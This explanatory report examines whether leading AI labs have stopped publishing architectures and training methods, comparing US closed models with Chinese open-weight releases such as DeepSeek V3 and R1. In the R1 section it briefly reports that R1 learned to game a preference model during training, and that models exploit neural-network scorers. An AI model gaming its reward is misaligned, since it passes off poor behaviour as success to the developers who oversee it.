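# Whether frontier AI labs have stopped publishing their architectures and training methods, and what that means for the US-China race

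## What an AI developer can publish or keep secret

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of examples. Companies build chatbots, coding assistants and other products on these models. People in the field call the most capable ones at any given time frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the leading American developers, sell access to their best models and have said little since 2023 about how they build them. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, have let anyone download models that trail the American ones by months, and have often explained in some detail how they made them. Observers disagree about whether open release at the frontier has ended, and about whether secret methods or the supply of advanced chips decides which country is ahead. Developers usually publish some of their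 work and keep the rest secret, and both disputes depend on which parts they publish.

### The parts of a model

A model's architecture is the design of its network, meaning its layers, their sizes and how they connect. The network contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start as random values. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the network predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) in a text, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This is repeated over trillions of tokens. In the second stage, post-training, the developer gives the model examples of good answers and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely. "Training methods" covers all the developer's choices in both stages, including how to select and mix the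 data, how fast to change the weights and which tasks to reward.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scorecard of what AI companies disclose, reports that AI21 Labs gave a figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and none in 2025. Outsiders can often estimate the figure themselves. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight for each token of training text, so a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer that wants to hide its compute therefore also has to hide the model's size or the volume of data. A figure for the final training run leaves out earlier experiments, and the index scores the two amounts separately.

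A developer can also publish its code and the results of its evaluations (tests of what the model can do and how safely it behaves). *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) gives a more detailed list of 17 components and sorts them into three classes. The lowest class requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report and evaluation results, among other things. The next class adds the code for training and testing, and the highest adds the datasets and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training.

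Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, or not at all. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer publishes the data and training code. A fully open model comes with weights, training data, code and a description detailed enough for others to reproduce it. The table shows the usual pattern, though individual releases differ from it.

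| | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Private | Downloadable | Downloadable, often with checkpoints |
| Architecture | Mostly withheld | Visible in the download | Published |
| Training methods | Withheld or sketched | Described as far as the developer chooses | Published with settings |
| Training data | Withheld | Usually withheld | Published |
| Training compute | Usually withheld | Sometimes stated | Stated, or calculable from the rest |
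| Code | Withheld | For running the model, rarely for training it | For training and running |
| Evaluation results | Published, but outsiders can test only through the service | Published, and outsiders can rerun tests on the weights | Published with the test code |

The labels "open" and "closed" apply to individual models rather than companies. OpenAI keeps its best models closed but released two open-weight models in August 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report also divides closed models by level of access. Some are used only inside the company, some are available only through a single app, and others accept requests from any paying customer's software. A rival can learn much more from the last kind, because its software can collect answers in bulk.

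Full openness is uncommon, but there are recent examples. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a release that includes the training and evaluation code, major checkpoints and every training dataset, though users must accept a use policy before downloading the final models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similar release, with checkpoints from each stage, training settings and data mixtures.

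Most open-weight developers disclose far less. On the 100-point scale of Wan and colleagues, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the average of about 41 for all 13 companies, while IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release weights, averaged 81. These scores are only a rough guide to secrecy about methods, because 34 of the 100 questions concern the resources that go into building a model, and many of the others cover topics such as usage statistics and whistleblower policies. Companies that prepared their own submissions also scored higher, and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not prepare theirs. Still, the spread is wide enough to show that a company can release its weights and keep most other information secret.

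### The dispute over "open source"

Developers and journalists often call open-weight models "open source". The term comes from ordinary software, where programmers write source code and a compiler turns it into a binary, the file that the computer runs. Someone who has only the binary can use the program but can hardly change it.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. Version 1.0 requires that everyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most open-weight models do not meet this definition. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers who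 tested the definition passed Pythia, OLMo and T5, which come from research groups and Google. They failed Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral because of missing components, incompatible licences or both.

Some critics find this definition too strict, and others find it too lax. The security writer Bruce Schneier takes the second view in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*. He argues that training data is a neural network's source code because it programs the network, and that letting developers withhold some of it serves companies that want both secrecy and the open-source label. The Open Source Initiative replies that data and source code are different, and that developers often have the right to train on data, such as medical records, but not to share it. It argues that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a niche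 of models that need only freely shareable data.

The opposite complaint is that the definition asks for too much. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter in *open weights open source* argued that people who want to modify a model start from its weights, because training a similar one from scratch costs vastly more and is not modification. On that view, openly licensed weights with code for further training should be enough, a test that most Chinese models pass and Llama does not. Another participant replied that a binary is still not source code, however expensive it was to compile.

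Each side is right about a different use. Weights are enough to adapt a model to a new task but not to build the next model, which is what matters in a race between countries. Developers also benefit from calling a model open, which helps explain why the argument is heated. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) discusses "open-washing", the practice of claiming openness for its reputational or legal benefits while withholding what would make a model fully open.

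### What a download shows

To run a model, a computer needs the weights, the number of layers, the size of each layer and the order in which to apply them, so a usable release includes a configuration file and working code. Raschka (2026), in *My Workflow for Understanding LLM Architectures*, uses these files to work out a model's architecture. Raschka writes that companies' technical reports have become less detailed, but that anyone can check the file and the code, and that code that works must describe the model correctly. This method can't be used on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which offer nothing to download.

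A reader can learn a lot about DeepSeek V4 this way. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.config*, a documentation page for the chipmaker's training software, lists default settings of 43 layers and 256 routed "experts", six of which process each token. In this mixture-of-experts design, each layer contains many parallel sub-networks (the experts) and sends each token through only a few of them, so the model can have many weights without using all of them at every step.

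No comparable file records how the weights got their values. Each weight is the net result of many small adjustments, and its final value doesn't show which texts caused them or in what order. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (2025) lists what open-weight developers often leave out: training data, optimisation techniques, training schedules and hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each adjustment). The weights don't record failed experiments either. Readers learn about all of this only if the developer chooses to publish it, as DeepSeek has done in several of its reports.

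Researchers have begun to recover some of the missing information. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset) and estimated what share of the new data came from each source. In their best results, the estimates were off by an average of about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for GPT-2, small models from 2018 and 2019. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a way to use a model's weights to pick substitute texts from a large collection, so that a model trained on them comes close to the original. Both methods deal with fine-tuning data. Neither paper attempts the much larger problem of working out a frontier model's pre-training recipe, or the tasks and rewards used in its reinforcement learning.

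### What makes a model capable

AI capability depends on four main inputs: compute, methods, data and staff. Compute has grown fastest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs have grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010. Data has grown too, and developers now supplement text from the public web with licensed collections, text they pay people to write, and text generated by other models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *Open-weight models* that training data per active weight in open-weight models has risen by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022.

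Staff matter because they invent the methods and remember which ideas failed. *The Openness of AI* (Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2014 top AI researchers already earned as much as top quarterback prospects in American football, and that Dario Amodei took 14 researchers with him when he left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

Comparing a better method with more chips requires a common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) uses the compute-equivalent gain, C′/C, where C is the compute actually used and C′ is the compute needed to get the same result without the method. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that scores 60% on a test, and a new method raises the score to 70% for the same compute. If the developer would have needed 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach 70% without the method, the gain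 is 5.

If the gain of 5 also holds at smaller scales, the new method needs only a fifth of the compute, 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to reach the old score of 60%. A country with a fifth of its rival's computing power could then match the rival, but only until the rival learned the method. When developers improve their methods and add compute in the same period, the two gains multiply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the product, called "effective compute", has been growing more than tenfold a year for pre-training alone.

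The unit has weaknesses. A gain on one test may disappear on another. Davidson and colleagues estimated that an early method of training on human feedback produced a gain above 3,900 for following instructions, but found no gain on many standard language tests. Gains can also depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of two designs, the transformer (the basis of nearly all current language models) and the older LSTM. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. A developer with few chips may therefore get less out of a published method than a developer with many. Multiplying the gains from separate improvements can also overstate their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of about 8 for a set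 of changes whose individual gains multiplied to about 22.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, so that it gains some of the other's abilities without repeating the work that produced them. In one case that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, a small model trained on a larger model's detailed explanations improved about as much as it would have with ten times the training compute. This distillation used roughly 2.5% as much compute as the small model's original training.

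Governments care about these distinctions because they can control some inputs far more easily than others. In October 2022 the United States imposed export controls on the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, with China as the main target. Officials can license, count and sometimes seize chips because they are physical goods, but no government can recall a published method once people have read it, or weights once people have copied them. Better methods can also partly make up for having fewer chips. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues observe in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that many Chinese developers adopted the mixture-of-experts design, which developers elsewhere already used, because it gets more out of limited computing power. Gundlach and colleagues take its compute-equivalent gain to be about 2. At that value, a developer that adopts the design needs about half as many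 chips, though its American rivals can adopt it just as freely.

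## The case that leading labs have stopped publishing their methods

Until about 2022, a company that built a leading language model usually published a paper giving the model's size and design, the sources of its training data and many of the settings. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta no longer do this for their best models, though they stopped at different times and differ in what they still disclose. Publishing a method and releasing weights are largely separate choices. OpenAI explained how it made GPT-3 but kept the weights private, whereas in October 2026 Meta announced the weights of a very large model but said almost nothing about how it had made the model.

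### OpenAI before and after GPT-4

OpenAI published GPT-2's design in February 2019 but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full weights because it feared that people would use the model to generate deceptive text. It released the full weights that November. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, which had ten times as many weights as any earlier model of its kind. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and never released the model, but the paper explained most of how to build it. Meta's researchers used that information in 2022 to train OPT-175B, which they designed to roughly match GPT-3's size and performance.

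OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) broke with this practice. It describes GPT-4 as a transformer pre-trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training. OpenAI gave no further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

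| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Layers | 48 | 96 | Withheld |
| Training data | About 8 million web pages, and how OpenAI chose them | 300 billion tokens, with the share from each of five sources | "Publicly available" and licensed data |
| Training compute | Not stated | About 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | Withheld |
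| Training settings | A few | Learning rates, batch sizes and schedule | Withheld |
| Access to the model | Weights, in stages | Paid service | Paid service |

The report does devote a section to one technical achievement, and that section shows the new style of publishing. OpenAI wanted to know how well GPT-4 would perform before paying for the whole training run. Its staff trained much smaller models, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c to their results. Here L is the final loss (a measure of prediction error), C is the compute, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The curve predicted GPT-4's loss accurately. OpenAI's researchers had already published a formula of this kind in 2020. The new part was a set of "infrastructure and optimization methods" that made large models' performance predictable from small ones, and OpenAI did not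 describe them. Even the graph of the results gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't recover the true amount.

OpenAI said it would give more details to third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. James Vincent reported in The Verge that week that critics suspected OpenAI was hiding its training data to avoid copyright claims. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Vincent that training data is a form of technology, and that the company kept it secret for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He also said that OpenAI's earlier openness had been a mistake.

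Later events made the legal explanation more plausible. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Listing the sources of training data makes such lawsuits easier to bring. But copyright holders cannot sue over a layer count or a FLOP figure, so legal risk explains at most the secrecy about data. Competition explains the rest more easily than safety does, because OpenAI has since released weights and design details for weaker models.

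### Google since the Transformer

Google's researchers introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper and released the code. *Attention Is All You Need* described the design layer by layer and gave the training settings. OpenAI built the GPT series on the transformer. In 2022, Google's PaLM paper still gave the model's size (540 billion weights), the amount of training text and the mix of sources. In May 2023, two months after GPT-4 was released, Google withheld the size and architectural details of PaLM 2 from its report on the model. The first Gemini report, published that December, gave sizes only for the two smallest versions, which Google had designed to run on phones.

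Google has been slightly more forthcoming than OpenAI since then. It has said that Gemini models from version 1.5 onwards use a mixture-of-experts design. The November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro repeats this and names the type of chip Google used, but doesn't give the number of experts, the size of the model or the quantity of data. A competitor would learn little from the card, since most large models now use some version of that design.

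Google DeepMind has also tightened its rules for publishing research, according to an April 2025 Financial Times investigation. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to passages reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

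Many outlets repeated this story, but all drew on the same interviews, so it counts as one piece of evidence. It still matters because it concerns research papers as well as product announcements. Such a rule delays and filters papers without banning them, but companies replace their best models several times a year, so a paper that appears six months late may well describe a method its developer has already improved on.

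DeepMind's priorities appear to have continued to shift. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* cites a July 2026 Financial Times report that DeepMind had disbanded the team behind AlphaFold, the protein-structure system that won its creators a Nobel Prize. DeepMind had published AlphaFold's method and code. The reorganisation is evidence about Google's research strategy more than its publication rules, so it is weaker evidence than the embargo.

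### Meta's changes of course

For several years, Meta was the main American counterexample. In a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, its CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, compared open models to the Linux operating system and argued that Meta could afford to release its models because it didn't make its money by selling access to them. Alongside the essay, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights and came close to the best closed models of the time. In the accompanying paper, Meta reported that it had trained that version on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and discussed the data mixture, the post-training and the hardware failures that interrupted the run. No leading American company has since published as full an account of its best model.

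A year later Zuckerberg was more guarded, writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, 2025). In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI division. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called it a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy, since the company would not make the design or code public. At launch, only selected partners could connect their software to the model, through a private preview. Fortune (2026) said this made Muse Spark more proprietary than the models that Meta's rivals sold.

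Meta then partly returned to openness. In August, Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that the greatest danger from AI was that a single company or government would control it, and promised to resume some open releases, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model distilled from Muse Spark. It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) describes as Meta's most advanced model on the market.

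On October 12, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced two models that customers can use only through Meta's own services. Three days later, Meta released the weights of a weaker model, Muse Spark 1.2, under the name Muse Spark Open. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has since said that Meta does not usually open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, as reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). Kitson contrasts this policy with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

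Muse Spark Open is still a substantial release. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active for each token, and offers it under a custom licence that limits commercial use. Developers can also adapt the model with the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning software announced in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). But Meta's announcement has nothing comparable to the Llama 3.1 paper's account of data and training. Using the rule of six operations per active weight per token, outsiders can estimate that each trillion tokens of training text required about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, but they cannot estimate the total from Meta's post because it does not give the number of tokens.

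Meta discloses less about Muse Wonder. Its announcement names the data center where training took place and describes the underlying models as larger and stronger than Muse Spark's. The passage on scaling gives no figures for size, data or compute.

### What companies disclose about their current models

Closed developers now put most of their technical disclosure into system cards or model cards, which they publish with new models and which deal mainly with safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is more than 70 pages long. According to its table of contents, about one page covers "Model Data and Training" and about 27 cover monitorability (whether people can detect bad behavior by reading a model's written reasoning). The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model's improvement to "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement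 learning, and alignment".

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has a section with the same title. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads these cards closely and skips whatever looks as expected. His long review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), has no heading for that section and goes straight from the safety overview to OpenAI's internal use of the model. Based on OpenAI's 2025 cards, a reader would expect the section to contain a paragraph saying that the data came from the public internet, partners, users and contractors, and that reinforcement learning taught the model to reason.

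Anthropic follows a similar pattern. Its card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, lists the same broad kinds of training data, plus text generated by Anthropic's own models, but doesn't give the model's size or training compute. Anthropic has never published either figure for a Claude model. It was more open before it had a product. Its research papers from 2021 and 2022 described models with up to 52 billion weights.

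The cards have sometimes been late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one and still had not published it when Fortune (2025) reported on the omission in April. Google's eventual card was brief, as was Meta's for Llama 4, and OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", according to Fortune (2025). Cards published on time would have revealed little about training methods, so these lapses are stronger evidence about the labs' safety commitments than about their trade secrecy.

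Since January 2026 a California law, AB 2013, has required developers to post summaries of their training datasets, including the sources, the types of data and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have posted theirs, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. But the law doesn't require developers to disclose the proportions of the data mix or their filtering methods, which are what a competitor would want.

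### What the transparency scores measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a rough comparison of companies, based on 100 questions that range from how a company builds a model to how people use it. In the newest scores, from December 2025, IBM came first with 95, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66, according to Aigazine. The four leading American developers scored much lower, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31.

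The average score fell significantly, from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, Stanford (2025) reported. Some of that fall reflects changes in the index, because Wan and colleagues rewrote the questions for 2025 and scored a different group of companies, including Chinese ones for the first time. Meta's decline is striking but calls for the same caution. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* ranked Meta's Llama 2 highest of ten models in the first edition, in 2023, and Meta came ninth of 13 companies in 2025.

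The answers to individual questions are more useful here than the totals. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that OpenAI, Google, Amazon, xAI, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero on every question about the model itself. One of these questions covers size, components, architecture, and the kinds of input and output, so a company can fail it while disclosing some of these items, as Google does. Stanford HAI found that ten of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, published none of the key information about environmental impact. That matters for methods too, because outsiders could estimate training compute from the energy consumed.

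### The exceptions

Several American organisations publish what the leading companies withhold. The most complete releases come from Ai2, a nonprofit institute in Seattle. In November 2025 it released Olmo 3, a set of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with their weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Nano the following month with its training recipe and the data it had the right to redistribute. Nvidia has a commercial reason to do this, since it sells chips for training models. Arcee, a small company, released Trinity Large in January 2026 under a permissive licence. The model has about 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens.

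Olmo 3 and Trinity Large are fairly modest in scale. By the six-operations rule, the largest Olmo 3 model and Trinity Large each took a little over 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly 3% of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Other developers can learn a good deal from them about how to train a capable model at that scale, but not which methods the leaders use on runs many times larger. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the value of a method can change with scale.

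OpenAI's exception is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025, two days before GPT-5. The larger has 117 billion weights, and OpenAI disclosed its number of layers and experts and its training time of 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI described the data only as "trillions of tokens", and it compared the reinforcement learning to that of o3, an earlier closed model, without explaining either model's method. Google does something similar with its Gemma models. It published the size and token count of Gemma 3 in March 2025, the same month it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Both companies are willing to publish architectures and even compute figures for models that don't compete with their best products.

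Published safety research complicates this case, because some of it is also research on training. In December 2022 Anthropic described Constitutional AI, a way to train a model using its own criticisms of its answers, guided by written principles. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* appeared in May 2023, two months after the GPT-4 report. It showed that a system that checks every step of a mathematical solution picks out correct solutions more reliably than one that checks only the final answer. OpenAI also released the 800,000 human ratings used in the work. Anyone working on reasoning models could use that result. The claim that the leading labs publish no methods at all is therefore false, and was false even just after GPT-4.

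### What has stopped, and since when

Despite these exceptions, the leading American companies no longer publish the size, data, compute and training methods of their best models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all stopped within about two months in 2023, and Meta stopped three years later.

| Company | Last leading model with a published size and data volume | First without them | What it still publishes |
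|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Safety tests, some research, weights of weaker models |
| Google | PaLM (2022) | PaLM 2 (May 2023) | Safety tests, much research after review, Gemma weights |
| Anthropic | Research models only (2022) | Claude (March 2023) | Safety tests and safety research |
| Meta | Llama 4 (April 2025) | Muse Spark (April 2026) | Weights of models below its best |

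The table covers only what companies choose to publish about the models they sell, and Chinese developers follow a different practice. Meta's position is also less settled than the other companies'. Muse Spark 1.2 became available for anyone to download in October 2026, which made its architecture public but not its training recipe. Meta therefore kept the architecture secret only until it had something better to sell.

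## The case that open release continues, mainly from China

People who think open release continues argue that an engineer can still look up how to build a model a few months behind the best ones, even if OpenAI and Google don't resume open release. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund. In December 2024 and January 2025 it released the models V3 and R1, with papers that give the architecture, most of the training settings and the cost of V3's final training run. Other Chinese developers have since released models up to four times larger, with their own reports.

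### Mixture of experts in DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a transformer with 61 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's vector (here a list of 7,168 numbers) separately. Most of a large model's weights are in the feed-forward steps. An ordinary "dense" model uses all of these weights for every token, so doubling the weights roughly doubles the computation.

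In all but the first three layers, V3 has 257 small feed-forward networks, the experts, in place of one big one. One expert processes every token. A router picks eight of the other 256 in three steps:

1. It compares the token's vector u with a vector that represents each expert, and turns the result into a score s between 0 and 1.
2. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. It divides each of those eight scores by their sum, which gives weights g that add up to 1.

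The layer's output is then u + E₀(u) + Σ gᵢEᵢ(u), where E₀ is the expert that every token uses and the sum runs over the eight selected experts. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion, about 5.5%, for each token.

Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. An expert that receives slightly more tokens early in training learns faster and then receives even more, while others learn almost nothing. Developers used to counter this by adding a penalty to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias that affects only which eight experts the router selects for each token. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underloaded ones by a small fixed amount.

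To test the idea, DeepSeek trained two otherwise identical models with about 229 billion weights on 578 billion tokens. Replacing the penalty with the bias raised the score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 40.2 to 46.3, and on GSM8K, a mathematics test, from 70.7 to 74.5. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.3 to 67.2. Each run took about 2% as much compute as V3, and rivals can learn the results from the report without repeating the experiment.

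### Multi-head latent attention

A language model writes one token at a time. For each new token, the attention step compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector for every earlier token, and uses the results to set how much of each earlier token's "value" vector to add in. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software stores them in memory, in the "KV cache". With long documents and many users, this cache can take up more memory than anything else.

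V3 has 128 attention heads, which run in parallel in each layer, and each head's keys and values are 128 numbers long. Standard attention would therefore store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in V2 in May 2024, stores a compressed version instead. If h is the token's vector, the layer computes

c = W₁h, k = W₂c, v = W₃c

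where W₁, W₂ and W₃ are matrices that the model learns in training. The first squeezes 7,168 numbers into a latent vector c of only 512, and the other two rebuild the keys and values for all 128 heads from c. The cache needs to hold only c and a 64-number key that records the token's position, 576 numbers in all, or about 57 times fewer.

At two bytes per number, a 128,000-token document would need about 9 gigabytes of cache across V3's 61 layers, compared with about 510 gigabytes for standard attention. A single H800, the Nvidia chip that DeepSeek used, has 80 gigabytes of memory. This comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because few large models still use standard attention. In Meta's Llama 3.1, groups of heads share their keys and values, so the cache holds only 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. That is about four times as many as in V3, rather than the 57 times as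 many that standard attention would need.

Researchers outside DeepSeek now build on the method. *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents* (2026), for example, applies it to a design that runs the same layers several times.

### How R1 learned to reason

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) fully described a working method for training one. The method's central algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), came from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a much smaller model.

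Reinforcement learning needs a yardstick, because a reward of 1 means little unless the software knows what reward to expect. The usual algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the expected reward, which uses a lot of extra memory and compute. GRPO drops that network. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the software compares each answer with the group's average:

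Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ is its "advantage". DeepSeek used groups of 16. Suppose four answers are right and earn 1, while 12 are wrong and earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The software then adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. It also limits the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, so training needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

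DeepSeek first applied GRPO to V3's base model without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. It used simple rules to set the rewards, with a program that checked final answers in mathematics and ran tests on code. Answers in the right format received a further reward. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to score these tasks, because models learn to exploit such scoring. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model's answers grew much longer, although it was not instructed to write more.

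The result, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples, a second round of supervised training and a second round of reinforcement learning. The paper gives learning rates, batch sizes and step counts for these stages. It also reports that a reward for sticking to one language slightly lowered performance, and that too much training against a preference model led R1 to game it. The first version of the paper had a section on unsuccessful attempts. One was rewarding individual steps of a solution, a method OpenAI had studied in 2023, which DeepSeek found did not carry over well to large-scale reinforcement learning.

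### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with US export controls.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

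DeepSeek had said that this total left out earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data, but many news reports compared it with American companies' whole budgets. The figure also omits salaries and the cost of acquiring data, because it covers only chip time at an assumed rental price. Post-training appears to cost almost nothing partly because V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, which DeepSeek had to train separately. The version of the R1 paper published in Nature in September 2025 gives the cost of R1's own training as $294,000, excluding the cost of V3's base model.

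*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubted the numbers altogether. It compares DeepSeek-V3's 2.8 million hours with the 30.84 million H100 hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1, which performed no better.

DeepSeek published enough for anyone to check whether this is plausible. The six-operations rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens. Dividing that by the pre-training hours gives roughly 340 trillion operations per second per chip, about a third of the chip's rated speed at 16-bit precision. Meta's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 30.84 million hours gives almost exactly the same rate, so DeepSeek did not claim to run its chips unusually fast. Its run was cheaper mainly because each token passed through 37 billion weights instead of 405 billion. The headline figure can therefore be explained without a hidden cluster, though this check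 can't show how many trial runs came first.

### The 2026 releases and the designs they share

Chinese developers released larger models in 2026. Z.ai published *GLM-5* (2026) in February and has since updated the model to GLM-5.2. DeepSeek followed with V4, Moonshot AI with Kimi K3 in July, and Alibaba with Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion weights, in August. Moonshot released the weights of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on November 4. The developers concede they trail the best closed models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts the lag at about three to six months on reasoning tests.

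| | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Kimi K2 (2025) | GLM-5 (2026) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Kimi K3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion | 744 billion | 1.6 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Active per token | 37 billion | 33 billion | 40 billion | 49 billion | 104 billion |
| Experts the router selects | 8 of 256 | 8 of 384 | 8 of 256 | 6 of 384 | 16 of 896 |
| Attention | Latent | Latent | Latent, sparse | Compressed, partly sparse | Linear in 69 layers, latent in 24 |
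| Optimizer | AdamW | Muon | Muon | Muon | Muon |

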